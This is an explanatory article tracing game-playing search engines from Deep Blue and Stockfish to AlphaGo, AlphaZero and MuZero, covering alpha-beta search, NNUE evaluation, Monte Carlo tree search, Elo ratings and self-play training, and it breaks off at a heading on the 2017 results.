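# Superhuman Game-Playing Search Engines from Deep Blue to AlphaZero and MuZero

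## What a game-playing search engine is

A game-playing search engine is a computer program that chooses moves in a board game by examining and comparing positions that could follow from the current one. The best-known engines play chess, and the strongest have played better than any person for about twenty years. Other programs have since overtaken people at Go, an East Asian game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones, and at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own.

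*Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), a study of game programs in the language of economics, formally describes the structure that the three games share. Two players take turns, both see the whole board, and chance plays no part. The rules determine which position each move leads to, so a program can work out the result of a move without playing it.

### One position

In one simple chess ending, White has a king on g1, a rook on a1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on c8 and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h7. Letters name the columns, counting from White's left, and numbers name the rows, counting from White's side. It is White's turn, and White's rook can take the undefended pawn on a7.

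White has 19 legal moves here: eleven with the rook, six with the pawns and two with the king. Black has about 20 legal replies to each, so one move by each side leads to just over 400 continuations. The game tree represents everything that can still happen from here, with each position as a point and each legal move as a branch to the next point. Search means examining parts of this tree to choose a move.

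A search needs a way to compare the positions it reaches. An evaluation is a number that estimates how good a position is for one of the players. The crudest kind adds up each side's pieces at their traditional values, such as one point for a pawn and five for a rook. White starts with 8 points and Black with 9. Taking the pawn on a7 evens the count at 8, and no other move improves it, so a program that looked only one move ahead would take the pawn. Black's rook then moves to c1 and gives checkmate, because it attacks the king along White's back row, White's own pawns block the king's escape, and the white rook on a7 cannot get back to help. A program that looked one move further would find this move among Black's 20 possible replies and reject the capture. It might instead move the pawn on h2 forward one square, which gives the king an escape square and keeps the threat to the pawn on a7.

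This example uses the same poor evaluation throughout, and searching further ahead changed the choice. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game programs, Plaat (2026) traces the pairing of search with evaluation to a 1952 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing, and recalls wondering as a student whether intelligence could be so simple.

The third ingredient a program needs to look ahead is a model of the game, which gives the position that results from a move. *Structural Estimation* writes the model as a function, s′ = f(s, a), where s is the present position, a is a legal move and s′ is the next position. For the capture on a7, the function moves the rook, removes the pawn and passes the turn to Black. In most engines, programmers write f by hand, because it is just the rules of the game. MuZero, the latest of the programs considered here, trains a neural network (a very large formula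 whose numbers are adjusted during training) to do the same job.

### Why no program searches to the end

A program needs estimates because the game tree is too large for it to follow every branch to the end and count wins, losses and draws. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives the average number of legal moves in a position, and *Structural Estimation* gives the approximate number of possible positions in chess and shogi. *Sequencing Chess* (2016) cites an exact count of legal positions for Go but notes that only rough estimates exist for chess.

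| Game | Legal moves in an average position | Possible positions |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 35 | about 10⁴⁷ |
| Shogi | 80 | about 10⁷¹ |
| Go | 250 | 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ |

Chess has far fewer possible positions than the observable universe has atoms (about 10⁸⁰), while Go has far more. Even chess has far too many positions to store an answer for each one, since *Structural Estimation* puts humanity's total storage capacity on the order of 10²⁰ bytes.

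There are even more lines of play than positions, because many different orders of moves lead to the same position. *Are Large Vision Language Models Good Game Players?* (2025) assumes a typical chess game lasts 80 moves, counting both players' moves. With 35 choices at each move, that makes 35⁸⁰ lines, or about 10¹²³.

Faster computers do little to make such numbers manageable. Stockfish, a free chess engine maintained by volunteers, can search over 500 million positions a second in version 18 on the best hardware, according to its developers. At that speed, visiting each of the 10⁴⁷ chess positions would take about 6 × 10³⁰ years. In one minute, a program that examined every line would get between six and seven moves deep. Engines search much deeper by skipping most of the branches, but they still stop well short of the end of most games and have to rely on an evaluation of the positions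 they reach. Much of the difference between engines lies in which branches they skip and where their evaluations come from.

### Elo, and what "superhuman" means

Chess players measure strength on a scale named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only differences on it have a meaning: the gap between two ratings predicts the score when the two players meet, with a win counting as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, the formula is

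expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For a 200-point gap, the exponent is −½ and 10^(−½) is about 0.316, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76 points per game. The 400 in the formula was chosen for convenience. According to University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), American chess already grouped players into classes 200 points wide, and Elo set the scale so that a player one class above an opponent would score roughly three-quarters of the points.

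The International Chess Federation (FIDE) uses a printed table that differs slightly from the formula. In the rating regulations that FIDE (2023) approved, a 200-point lead again gives an expected score of 0.76, a 400-point lead gives 0.92, and any lead over 735 points gives 1.0. *FIDE ratings* (ChessBase, 2026) put Magnus Carlsen first among human players in December 2026 with 2804, his lowest rating since 2010. Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were each 12 points behind, which gives Carlsen an expected score of 0.52 against either of them.

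A program is superhuman at a game if it reliably beats the best human players, even if it doesn't play perfectly. A superhuman chess engine may still choose a losing move, and nobody has proved what the result of a chess game would be if both sides played perfectly from the opening position.

### From Deep Blue to MuZero

Four dates mark the way from engines that relied on human chess knowledge to one that works without written rules in its search.

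- 1997: Deep Blue, a machine that IBM built to search over written rules, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in New York, with two wins, three draws and a loss.
- 2016: AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, 4–1 in Seoul. Experts, as Plaat recalls, had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years off.
- 2017: DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go, with a search that a self-taught network guided.
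- 2019: DeepMind's MuZero reached the same standard in all three games, and played Atari video games as well, by searching over a model that it had learned.

### How strong engines are now

Stockfish's developers say version 18 is stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware. Stockfish 19, released by September 2026, is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18 in their tests.

The gap between engines and people is hard to express in Elo because the two are rated in separate pools. Engines earn their ratings against other engines, and each list has its own starting point. TechSpot's conclusion that Stockfish, which it rates at about 3653, stands nearly 800 points above Carlsen's peak is therefore unsound. Pohl (2026), who runs long test matches between engines, fixes Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, arguing that realistic human numbers ceased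 to exist once engines became superhuman. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 points in one variant of chess and 3829 in another. A match against people would not settle the matter either, because a player who wins every game has no definite rating relative to the losers. FIDE's table enters a notional 800 points for that case.

Handicap games are more informative. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, and some of its contributors run versions that start the game with pieces missing. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the version that plays without one of its rooks won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50, in blitz games of three minutes a side plus two seconds a move. It scored 75 per cent against opponents with an average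 rating of 2714, which corresponds to a performance rating of 2909. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Nakamura, now among the three highest-rated players in the world, lost one blitz match to Leela 14–2 with an extra knight and another 9½–4½ with an extra rook.

In March 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could win more than they lost over 30 blitz games in which Leela had given up its queen for a knight. Most players would resign at once in that position. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records that, of the grandmasters and international masters who tried, only Jeffery Xiong succeeded. He won 20 to 14 after losing on the first day.

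Short games make the engine look stronger because people make more mistakes when they hurry. In the Jerusalem event, the human players had 90 minutes each, while Leela kept to its blitz pace. Playing without a rook, it still won 18 of 31 games and lost 5, but against much weaker opponents, whose ratings averaged 2166. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these matches, estimates that in slow chess a strong grandmaster, rated about 2600, would be an even match for Leela if given an extra knight. His estimate is based on little slow play at knight odds. Even so, a grandmaster who needs an extra knight to break even has no realistic chance in a normal game.

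The evidence that engines play better than people is older for Go and shogi. After beating Lee Sedol, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in 2017. In January 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art beat Ke after giving him a two-stone handicap. In shogi, the program Ponanza won both games of a 2017 match against Amahiko Sato, who held the Meijin title, one of the game's highest honours. Matches between people and engines without a handicap have since lost most of their interest, because few people doubt the result.

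### The puzzle

A game-playing search engine considers where each possible action would lead, scores the outcomes, takes the action with the best prospects, and defeats every human opponent. Described this abstractly, it sounds worrying. The description is accurate but incomplete, and people disagree about whether this behavior amounts to having a goal.

Chess players use engines in their daily work. Engines are banned during play, but TechSpot describes them as indispensable in preparation for everyone from casual players to world champions. The contrast between this acceptance and worry about AI in general is sharpest in Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI research. *Hassabis on chess and AI* (ChessBase, 2026) credits him with creating AlphaZero and presents a video in which he explains a worry about AI going rogue, which hardly anyone has about a chess program.

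A chess engine may be harmless because its search covers only chess. Its model contains pieces and squares, its only actions are legal moves, and it can't consider anything outside the board. This explanation depends on rules that a programmer wrote, whereas MuZero searches with a model it learned in training. The open questions are what exactly makes a superhuman planner harmless when its rules are written for it, and how much of that protection remains when it learns them itself.

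## Deep Blue and Stockfish: search over written rules

Deep Blue and Stockfish follow a design that the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chips, divides it into three parts. The move generator applies the rules, the evaluation function scores the positions where the program stops looking, and the search control carries those scores back to the current position. The rules of chess are short and don't change, so most of the work since 1949 has gone into evaluation and search.

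### Minimax and alpha-beta

To carry scores back, a program has to assume how the opponent will play. Minimax assumes that both sides play their best, so a position takes the highest score among the positions one move ahead when the program is to move, and the lowest when the opponent is to move.

Suppose the program can play A, B or C, and the opponent has two replies to each. The evaluation scores the six resulting positions from the program's point of view.

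| Program's move | Score after one reply | Score after the other | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The opponent would answer each move with the reply that scores lower, so the program plays C, and the current position, the root of the tree, is worth 4. Move B could lead to the highest score, 9, but only if the opponent blundered.

Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer with less work. It first examines both replies to A, which is worth 3. The first reply to B scores 2, so B is worth at most 2. That is already worse than A, so the search skips B's other leaf (a position where the search stops), valued 9. The first reply to C scores 6, so C could still be better than A, and the search examines the second reply too. C turns out to be worth 4, which makes it the best move, and the search has examined five of the six leaves. The name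 refers to two limits that the search updates as it runs: alpha is the value the program has already secured, and beta is the value to which the opponent can hold it.

The saving depends on the order in which the search examines the moves, and in the worst order alpha-beta saves nothing. If the search had started with C, it would have needed only one reply to rule out A and one to rule out B, and it would have evaluated four leaves in total.

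Suppose a larger tree has b moves at every position and an even depth d. In the best case, the search examines only the leaves needed to prove the root's value. Proving that the program can get at least that value requires one good move at each of the program's turns and every reply at each of the opponent's, which makes b^(d/2) leaves. Proving that it can get no more requires every move by the program and one good reply to each, which makes another b^(d/2). The two sets share only the leaf at the end of the line in which both sides play best, so the total is 2b^(d/2) − 1. For b = 35 and d = 4, that is 2,449 leaves, compared with 1,500,625 for plain minimax.

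Halving the exponent lets a program search about twice as deep in the same time. Real programs never order moves perfectly, because a program that could do so would not need to search. Sturtevant (2013) gives b^(3d/4) leaves for an average ordering, or about 43,000 in the same example.

### Move order, stored positions and the horizon

Engines get a good move order through iterative deepening. They search the same position one ply ahead (a ply is a move by one side), then two, then three, and begin each round with the move that came out best in the round before. The early rounds add little work, because each extra ply multiplies the size of the search. Iterative deepening also ensures that the engine has a move ready when its time runs out.

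*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the other standard parts as they worked in Stockfish 8, the 2016 computer chess champion. One is a table of stored positions. When the engine reaches a position again through a different order of moves, it looks up the value and best move it found earlier instead of searching again.

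Stockfish 8 also skipped branches based on guesses. In null-move pruning, the engine lets one side pass. If that side's position is still so good that the opponent would have avoided it, the engine assumes that a real move would do at least as well and drops the branch. This guess fails when every available move would make the side's position worse, so the engine tries to detect such positions and not use the method there. Alpha-beta alone never changes the result of a search, but these extra cuts can, and engine programmers accept occasional errors in order to search deeper.

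A search has to stop somewhere, and it may stop in the middle of an exchange. If the last move is a queen taking a defended pawn, a count of the pieces shows a pawn gained, although the next move would lose the queen. Quiescence search deals with this by continuing past the normal limit with captures only. At each step, the side to move can either capture something or accept the position as it stands, which ends the line. Hsu reports an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search did as well as one without it that searched four plies deeper. Quiescence search made the tree two to four times larger, while four more plies usually make it up to a thousand times larger.

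A quiescence search limited to captures would miss Black's mating move to c1 in the ending described earlier, because that move captures nothing. Deep Blue's chips also examined some checks at this stage, including those that, like Black's move, leave the king no escape square.

A harder problem is the horizon effect, in which a program delays a loss past the limit of its search and then evaluates the position as if it had avoided the loss. Suppose the opponent can trap the program's bishop with a quiet pawn move and capture it a move later. A four-ply search finds the capture. But if the program first gives up a pawn in a way that forces a reply, the capture moves to the sixth ply. The evaluation at the fourth ply still counts the bishop, so the program gives up the pawn and then loses the bishop as well. A deeper search can still miss losses just past its own limit, so Deep Blue's designers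 made it search some lines much further than others.

### One move by Deep Blue

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a machine with 30 general-purpose processors, or nodes, each with 16 chess chips, for a total of 480 chips. One node was the master and the other 29 were workers. At tournament pace, the machine had about three minutes per move.

Deep Blue first looked for the position in an opening book of about 4,000 positions, prepared by grandmasters, chiefly Joel Benjamin. If the book had no entry, Deep Blue used a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games to give each known move a bonus or a penalty, depending on how often, how recently and how successfully strong players had chosen it. The bonus could be worth up to half a pawn, but the search could still overrule it.

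If a search was necessary, the master node set the evaluation weights to suit the position and loaded them into the chips. It ran the first few rounds of iterative deepening itself and then shared out the work. In a 12-ply search, according to Hsu, the master searched the first four plies, which produced about a thousand positions. The 30 nodes together searched four plies further from these positions, multiplying the number by about another thousand. The chips searched the last four plies and ran the quiescence search. The software on the nodes handled less than one per cent of the positions but controlled two thirds of the search depth.

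Each chip had the rules of chess built into its wiring. Its move generator was a grid of 64 cells, one for each square, and every cell sent out signals along the lines on which its piece could move. The circuit generated all the moves at once and returned them one at a time, starting with captures of the most valuable pieces by the least valuable. To test legality, the chip checked whether it could capture the enemy king. If it could, the opponent's last move had been illegal, and the chip abandoned that line of play. The chip processed 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, and Hsu estimates that an ordinary processor would have needed up to 40,000 instructions per position.

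During the 1997 match, Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second in searches longer than a minute. Its speed fell to about 100 million in positions full of threats and rose to nearly 200 million in quiet ones. Campbell and his co-authors report that a three-minute search reached an average full-width depth of 12.2 plies, which means that it covered every line for about six moves by each side, except those alpha-beta could safely skip. With about 35 legal moves per position, plain minimax would have had to score 35¹², or about 3.4 × 10¹⁸, positions to search 12 plies deep. That would have taken some 850 years at Deep Blue's average speed.

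#### The evaluation

Deep Blue's chips recognised about 8,000 features of a position, each with a value, and the evaluation was essentially the sum of those values. Some features were as simple as a certain piece on a certain square. Others combined several facts. The value of a rook on a column, for example, depended on whether either side had a pawn there, what protected or blocked the far end, how many rooks stood on the column and how close it was to the centre. If a friendly pawn blocked the column but might soon leave it by capturing an enemy pawn, the rook received about half the value of an open column. Campbell and colleagues consider this detail critical to the second game of the 1997 match.

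To save time, the chip first made a quick estimate from the pieces and their squares. It computed the full evaluation only if that estimate was inconclusive, which happened in about 15 per cent of positions in deep searches, according to Hsu.

#### Forcing lines

Strong players calculate a few lines very far and ignore the rest. Deep Blue's designers wanted some of this selectivity, partly because an earlier machine of theirs had lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, who had clearly looked further ahead than it had. They concentrated on forcing moves, which leave the opponent only one or two reasonable replies. Searching two plies deeper for every such exchange would have made the search endless, so they limited these extensions with a credit system.

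A move received credit if it was clearly better than all the alternatives, was the only legal move, or answered a serious threat. The program detected threats by letting one side pass and checking whether it quickly lost something. Credit came in quarters of a ply and added up along the line of play. Once a side had more than two plies of credit, the program extended the search by the excess, rounded up, so a credit of 2.5 added one ply and a credit of 3.25 added two. The program kept a separate total for each side, and when it used one side's credit, it subtracted the same amount from the other's. An isolated check therefore didn't extend the search, but a long series of checks and forced replies did.

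The software searched such lines to about 40 plies during the match, which reduced search depth everywhere else by roughly two plies. The designers chose this tradeoff and kept the full-width search as what they called insurance against simple errors. They left out null-move pruning because they had seen too little evidence for it, but later conceded that pruning might have improved the machine significantly.

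### From defeat in 1996 to victory in 1997

An earlier Deep Blue played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996 and lost 4–2. The score was level after four games. According to Hsu, Kasparov then found and exploited the machine's weaknesses, while the machine could not adapt comparably to him.

| | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess chips | 216 | 480 |
| Positions a second | 50–100 million | 100–200 million |
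| Evaluation features | about 6,400 | over 8,000 |
| Result against Kasparov | lost 4–2 | won 3.5–2.5 |

The machine became about twice as fast between the 1996 and 1997 matches, but the team judged that its search was already good enough and spent most of that time on the evaluation. They added many of the new features to fix specific faults seen in the 1996 games or in practice games against Benjamin, who had beaten a small version of the machine 2–0 before joining the project. The machine could not adapt by itself, so the designers made the weights adjustable in software and changed them between games in 1997.

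Speed and knowledge improved together, so the match can't show which mattered more. A better test came in early 1997, when a hardware fault slowed the team's single new chip to 7 to 14 per cent of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial chess program on a personal computer. The chip won all ten games it played against two leading commercial programs. Since the speeds were similar, the difference must have come from the chip's evaluation and from how it used the positions it searched. However, Hsu cautions that the commercial programs had serious weaknesses that the chip exploited repeatedly, so the score is weak evidence of its strength against people.

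The win over Kasparov is also weak evidence that engines outplay people. Deep Blue's performance corresponds to a rating of about 2875, but Hsu does not take a figure from six games seriously. The main evidence comes from the decades that followed.

Almost nothing in the 1997 version of Deep Blue was learned; people chose nearly all of it. The team used one automated tool to look for features whose weights seemed to make little difference, then reworked several of those features by hand. A second tool showed that the hand-set weights for the pawns sheltering the king were too low, and the team used it to adjust them.

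### How shogi engines learned to evaluate

Stockfish 8 still had the same basic form almost twenty years later. Silver and his co-authors write its evaluation as a weighted sum,

value = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s) + …,

where each φ measures one feature of the position s, such as the number of pawns or the safety of the king, and each w is its weight. People designed the features and set the weights with some help from automatic tuning.

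Researchers had tried for years to have chess programs learn their evaluation functions. Silver and colleagues list several programs that used a learned evaluation in an alpha-beta search. NeuroChess won only 13 per cent of its games against GnuChess, an ordinary program. Giraffe later reached the standard of an international master and DeepChess that of a strong grandmaster. None was as strong as the best handcrafted engines, because neural networks took too long to compute. An alpha-beta engine evaluates millions of positions a second, and a more accurate evaluation helps little if it slows the search enough to lose several plies of depth.

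Shogi programmers solved this problem first. Their engines used alpha-beta search, like chess engines, but learned weights had been common since 2009, when the source code of the engine Bonanza was published. Bonanza's evaluation gave a weight to each arrangement of a king and two other pieces. There were too many arrangements to weight by hand, so a training procedure adjusted the weights until the engine's search tended to choose the moves expert players had chosen. Bonanza won the world computer shogi championship in 2013.

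A sum of this kind is fast because, when a piece moves, the engine only subtracts the weights of the arrangements that have disappeared and adds those of the new ones. But the sum can't easily represent that an arrangement helps in one situation and is useless in another. *EUNN* (Nasu, 2018) proposed a neural network that could, while keeping most of the speed. Engine programmers call the design NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network".

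Each of its inputs is a 1 or 0 that shows whether a player's own king is on a particular square and a particular other piece is on another. The chess version has 40,960 inputs for each player, according to Näf's *NNUE*, because there are 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece and ten kinds of piece. The ending with the pawn on a7 has nine pieces besides the kings, so only nine of a player's inputs are 1. When White's rook takes the pawn, the inputs for the rook on a1 and the pawn on a7 change to 0, and the input for the rook on a7 changes to 1.

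The first layer of the network adds up one list of weights for every input that is on. After the capture, the engine can keep the old total, subtract two lists and add one. If a player's king moves, the engine has to recompute that player's total from scratch, since every input depends on the king's square. In Nasu's shogi network, this layer has about 32 million weights. The remaining layers, which the engine has to recompute for every position, have only about 17,000. Nasu chose these sizes so that the engine could search as many positions a second as it did with the old weighted sum.

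YaneuraOu, one of the engines that adopted the network, won the world computer shogi championship in 2019. Its search was based on Stockfish's. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, the shogi programmer Hisayori Noda built the network into a copy of Stockfish that year to give something back to the Stockfish community.

### Stockfish since 2020

Stockfish's maintainers adopted the network in August 2020. Their first version learned from millions of positions that a moderate-depth search had already evaluated, so it learned to estimate immediately what a search would take longer to find. Either the network or the older handcrafted evaluation could supply values for the same alpha-beta search, which made it unusually easy to measure the effect of changing only the evaluation. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports that in 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost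 8,543 and drew the rest, for a score of 63 per cent, or a gain of about 93 Elo points.

The maintainers kept the old handwritten evaluation in frozen form for several versions, hoping it might still help the network or the search, but by July 2023 they had given up on the idea. In a note on its removal, reprinted in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023), the developers described it as probably the best of its class but unimportant for the engine's strength, and estimated that it made up about a quarter of the code. The first official release without it was Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024.

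The source of the training data changed as well. From version 14, in 2021, the Leela Chess Zero project supplied billions of positions, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. For version 19, Stockfish's developers used hundreds of billions of positions and rescored them all with a strong Leela network, replacing the value attached to each position. Leela's network is much larger and slower than Stockfish's. Training the small network on the large one's estimates makes its evaluations more accurate while keeping it fast enough for alpha-beta search.

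People still decide what the network receives as input. Version 18 added inputs for threatened pieces, and version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns and removed some redundant threat inputs. Version 16.1 introduced a second, smaller network for positions that are easy to judge, much as Deep Blue's chips made a quick estimate first. The developers dropped the smaller network in version 19 because it sometimes performed poorly.

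Stockfish's search is still a written program, though it now makes small corrections as it runs. According to its developers, version 18 adjusts its evaluations during a search based on patterns in what that search has found so far. The rules are as strict as before, and version 19 has tighter checks on incoming positions. It reports an error and shuts down if it receives an invalid one.

*PAWN* (2026) puts the original Stockfish at about 2747 Elo and version 18 at 3692. With a gap of 945 points, the older program would be expected to score less than half a point in 100 games. Learning explains only part of that rise. Stockfish was already far stronger than any person when people still wrote its evaluation, so superhuman chess does not require a neural network or self-play. Written rules, search and a long list of human observations about chess were enough, given enough speed.

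The balance between writing and learning has nonetheless shifted a long way in four of these engines.

| Engine | What people wrote | What was learned from data |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Rules, search, about 8,000 features, nearly all the weights, the opening book | Weights for the pawns around the king; bonuses for opening moves, from 700,000 games |
| Bonanza (2013) | Rules, search, the kinds of arrangement to weigh | The weights, from expert games |
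| Stockfish 8 (2016) | Rules, search, features, many of the weights | The other weights, through automatic tuning |
| Stockfish 19 (2026) | Rules, search, the choice of network inputs | The whole evaluation, from positions that a Leela network scored |

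## AlphaZero: search guided by a self-taught network

Stockfish's evaluation network has to be small because an alpha-beta search uses it millions of times a second. AlphaZero instead uses a large, slow network, which helps its search select the relatively few positions it examines. DeepMind developed this design for Go, where alpha-beta had never worked well.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

By 2015, alpha-beta programs played chess, draughts and Othello better than any person, but the best Go programs were still at amateur level. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) attributes this to the size of the game tree and the difficulty of evaluating positions. With 250 legal moves in an average position, even a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search must evaluate 124,999 leaf positions to look four plies ahead, about fifty times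 as many as in chess, and a Go game lasts around 150 moves. Evaluation is also harder. A chess program can get a usable first estimate by counting pieces, but Go stones are all alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which may not become clear for dozens of moves.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which dates from 2006, let Go programs judge positions without an evaluation formula. The program plays a position out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves, and averages the results. These playouts are called rollouts, and the program runs more of them for moves that have done well so far. Plaat, who had grown up with minimax, says this upset his field's whole outlook, because minimax programs tried every move in case a harmless-looking one hid a deep attack, while MCTS deliberately missed moves. MCTS worked much better than minimax in Go, but progress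 then stalled at strong amateur level for years.

AlphaGo added a policy network and a value network to the search. Before any search, the policy network gave each legal move a probability, called the policy prior, so that the search could concentrate on a few moves. The value network estimated who would win, so that the search no longer depended on rollouts alone. DeepMind's team trained the first policy network on 30 million positions from an internet Go server, until it predicted the human expert's move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier programs. The team then improved a copy of the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and trained the value network on the results of the copy's games.

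When the team first trained the value network on every position from a collection of human games, it memorised the results, and its error on new games was about twice its error on the training games. They solved this by generating 30 million new games and taking only one position from each. The finished program scored a new position by averaging the value network's estimate and the result of one rollout. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, five months before the match with Lee Sedol.

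AlphaGo Zero, the next step, dropped the human games and learned only by playing against itself, starting from random weights. It also dropped the rollouts. DeepMind (2017) explains that it merged the two networks into one and took only the stones on the board as input, without the handmade features of earlier versions. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reports that after three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

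The same team also trained an identical network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. Changes to the network's design also contributed to the 100–0 score. In a separate test, a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added roughly 600 more.

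AlphaZero is a simplified version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi. It estimates the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess and shogi games can end in draws. It also does not use the symmetry of the Go board, because a chess position turned on its side is not equivalent to the original. DeepMind used the same type of network and almost the same settings for all three games but trained a separate copy for each.

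### One simulation

AlphaZero's search grows its tree one simulation at a time. For each move in the tree, the program stores the number of simulations that have passed through it (N), the average value from those simulations (Q) and the network's prior (P). Values range from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Each simulation has four steps: select, expand, evaluate and back up.

In the selection step, the program starts at the current position and follows the move with the highest score, where

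score = Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N).

The total is the number of visits to all the moves from the position, and c is a constant that sets the weight of the second term. The first term favours moves that have done well, while the second favours moves with a high prior and few visits so far. Suppose c is 1.25 and the program has made 16 visits, divided among three moves. Then c · √16 is 5, and move A scores 0.2 + 5 × 0.5/11, or 0.43.

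| Move | Visits (N) | Average value (Q) | Prior (P) | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| B | 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The program tries C, although C has the lowest average and the lowest prior, because a single visit gives little information about it. The program then applies the same rule from the opponent's point of view in the position after C, and continues down the tree this way until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.

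The program adds that position to the tree as a new leaf, along with its legal moves, each with no visits. It then runs the network once to get a value for the position and a prior for each new move. AlphaZero uses no rollouts, so unless the game is already over, the simulation's value comes only from this network run. Finally, the program backs the value up along the path it took. It adds one visit to each move on the path and updates the move's average value, reversing the sign at every level because one player's gain is the other's loss.

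Suppose the new leaf is worth −0.4 to the player choosing between A, B and C. C's two visits now have values of 0 and −0.4, so its average falls to −0.2. With 17 visits in total, its score is −0.2 + 1.25 × 0.2 × √17/3, or about 0.14. A still scores 0.43 and B scores 0.36, so the next simulation goes to A. If the three averages then stayed the same, A would receive 19 of the next 24 simulations and B the other 5 before C got another. C's second term keeps growing with the total number of visits while the simulations go to other moves. The search can therefore still return to any move with a prior above zero, whereas alpha-beta never returns to a branch once it has proved that the branch cannot affect the result.

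The value of c actually rises slowly with the number of visits. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MuZero, gives a formula in which c starts at 1.25. The rise is negligible at 16 visits, but c reaches about 5.2 after a million, so a longer search also considers a wider range of moves.

When its time runs out, AlphaZero plays the most visited move, which may not be the one with the highest average evaluation. The visit count is more reliable because a high average can come from two or three lucky visits, while a move gets hundreds of visits only if its average stays high.

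#### Averages instead of minimax

Although the search backs up averages, it still accounts for the opponent's best reply, because it also selects the opponent's moves by their scores and soon visits the stronger replies far more often. In the minimax example earlier, move B had one reply that left the program with 2 and another that left it with 9, so minimax values B at 2. One visit to each reply gives an average of 5.5, but after nine visits to the first reply and one to the second, the average is 2.7. With unlimited simulations, the average converges on the minimax value.

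In their 2017 paper on AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits neural networks, whose estimates are accurate on the whole but sometimes badly wrong. These errors tend to cancel in an average over many leaves, whereas minimax picks out extreme values and so tends to carry the largest errors up to the root. The explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it in isolation, and Stockfish has since combined a neural network with alpha-beta very successfully.

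### The training loop

At the start of training, the network's weights are random, so its priors and values mean nothing. Training then repeats a cycle:

1. The program plays games against itself, with 800 simulations for each move. It chooses moves in proportion to their visits, and adds some random noise to the priors at the root, so that the games vary.
2. For every position in a game, it records each move's share of the visits, written π, and the final result, written z, which is 1, 0 or −1.
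3. A training procedure adjusts the network's weights so that its priors, p, move closer to π and its value, v, moves closer to z.
4. The program uses the adjusted network in its next games.

This works because a search usually chooses better moves than the network's first guess. In the example, the network gave A, B and C priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After 41 visits, their shares of the visits were 0.71, 0.24 and 0.05, because the search had found that C was poor. Training moves the priors towards those shares, so the next search in a similar position spends fewer visits on C and can look further into A and B. That search produces better shares, which the network then learns to match.

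A single formula, the loss, measures how far the network is from its targets, and training adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is 0.8², or 0.64; after a draw it would be 0.04. The second term multiplies each move's share of the visits by the logarithm of its prior and adds up the products. With the minus sign in front, it is smallest when the priors equal the shares. In the example it is 0.86, and it would fall to 0.74 if the network matched the search exactly. The third term penalises large weights (θ is all the network's weights), which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games. Its c is a different constant from the one in the selection rule.

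The program generates the search shares itself, so the only outside information it learns from is the rules, which determine who has won. Learning can start near the end of a game, where simulations reach finished positions and return true results. Once the network can recognise positions that are about to be won or lost, searches from earlier positions can rely on its evaluations of them.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. After 19 hours it showed a grasp of the fundamentals, and after 70 it played balanced games with several battles going on at once. But it was surprisingly late to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things people learn about Go.

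AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the current best. AlphaZero skipped this test and always played with the latest weights.

### The 2017 results

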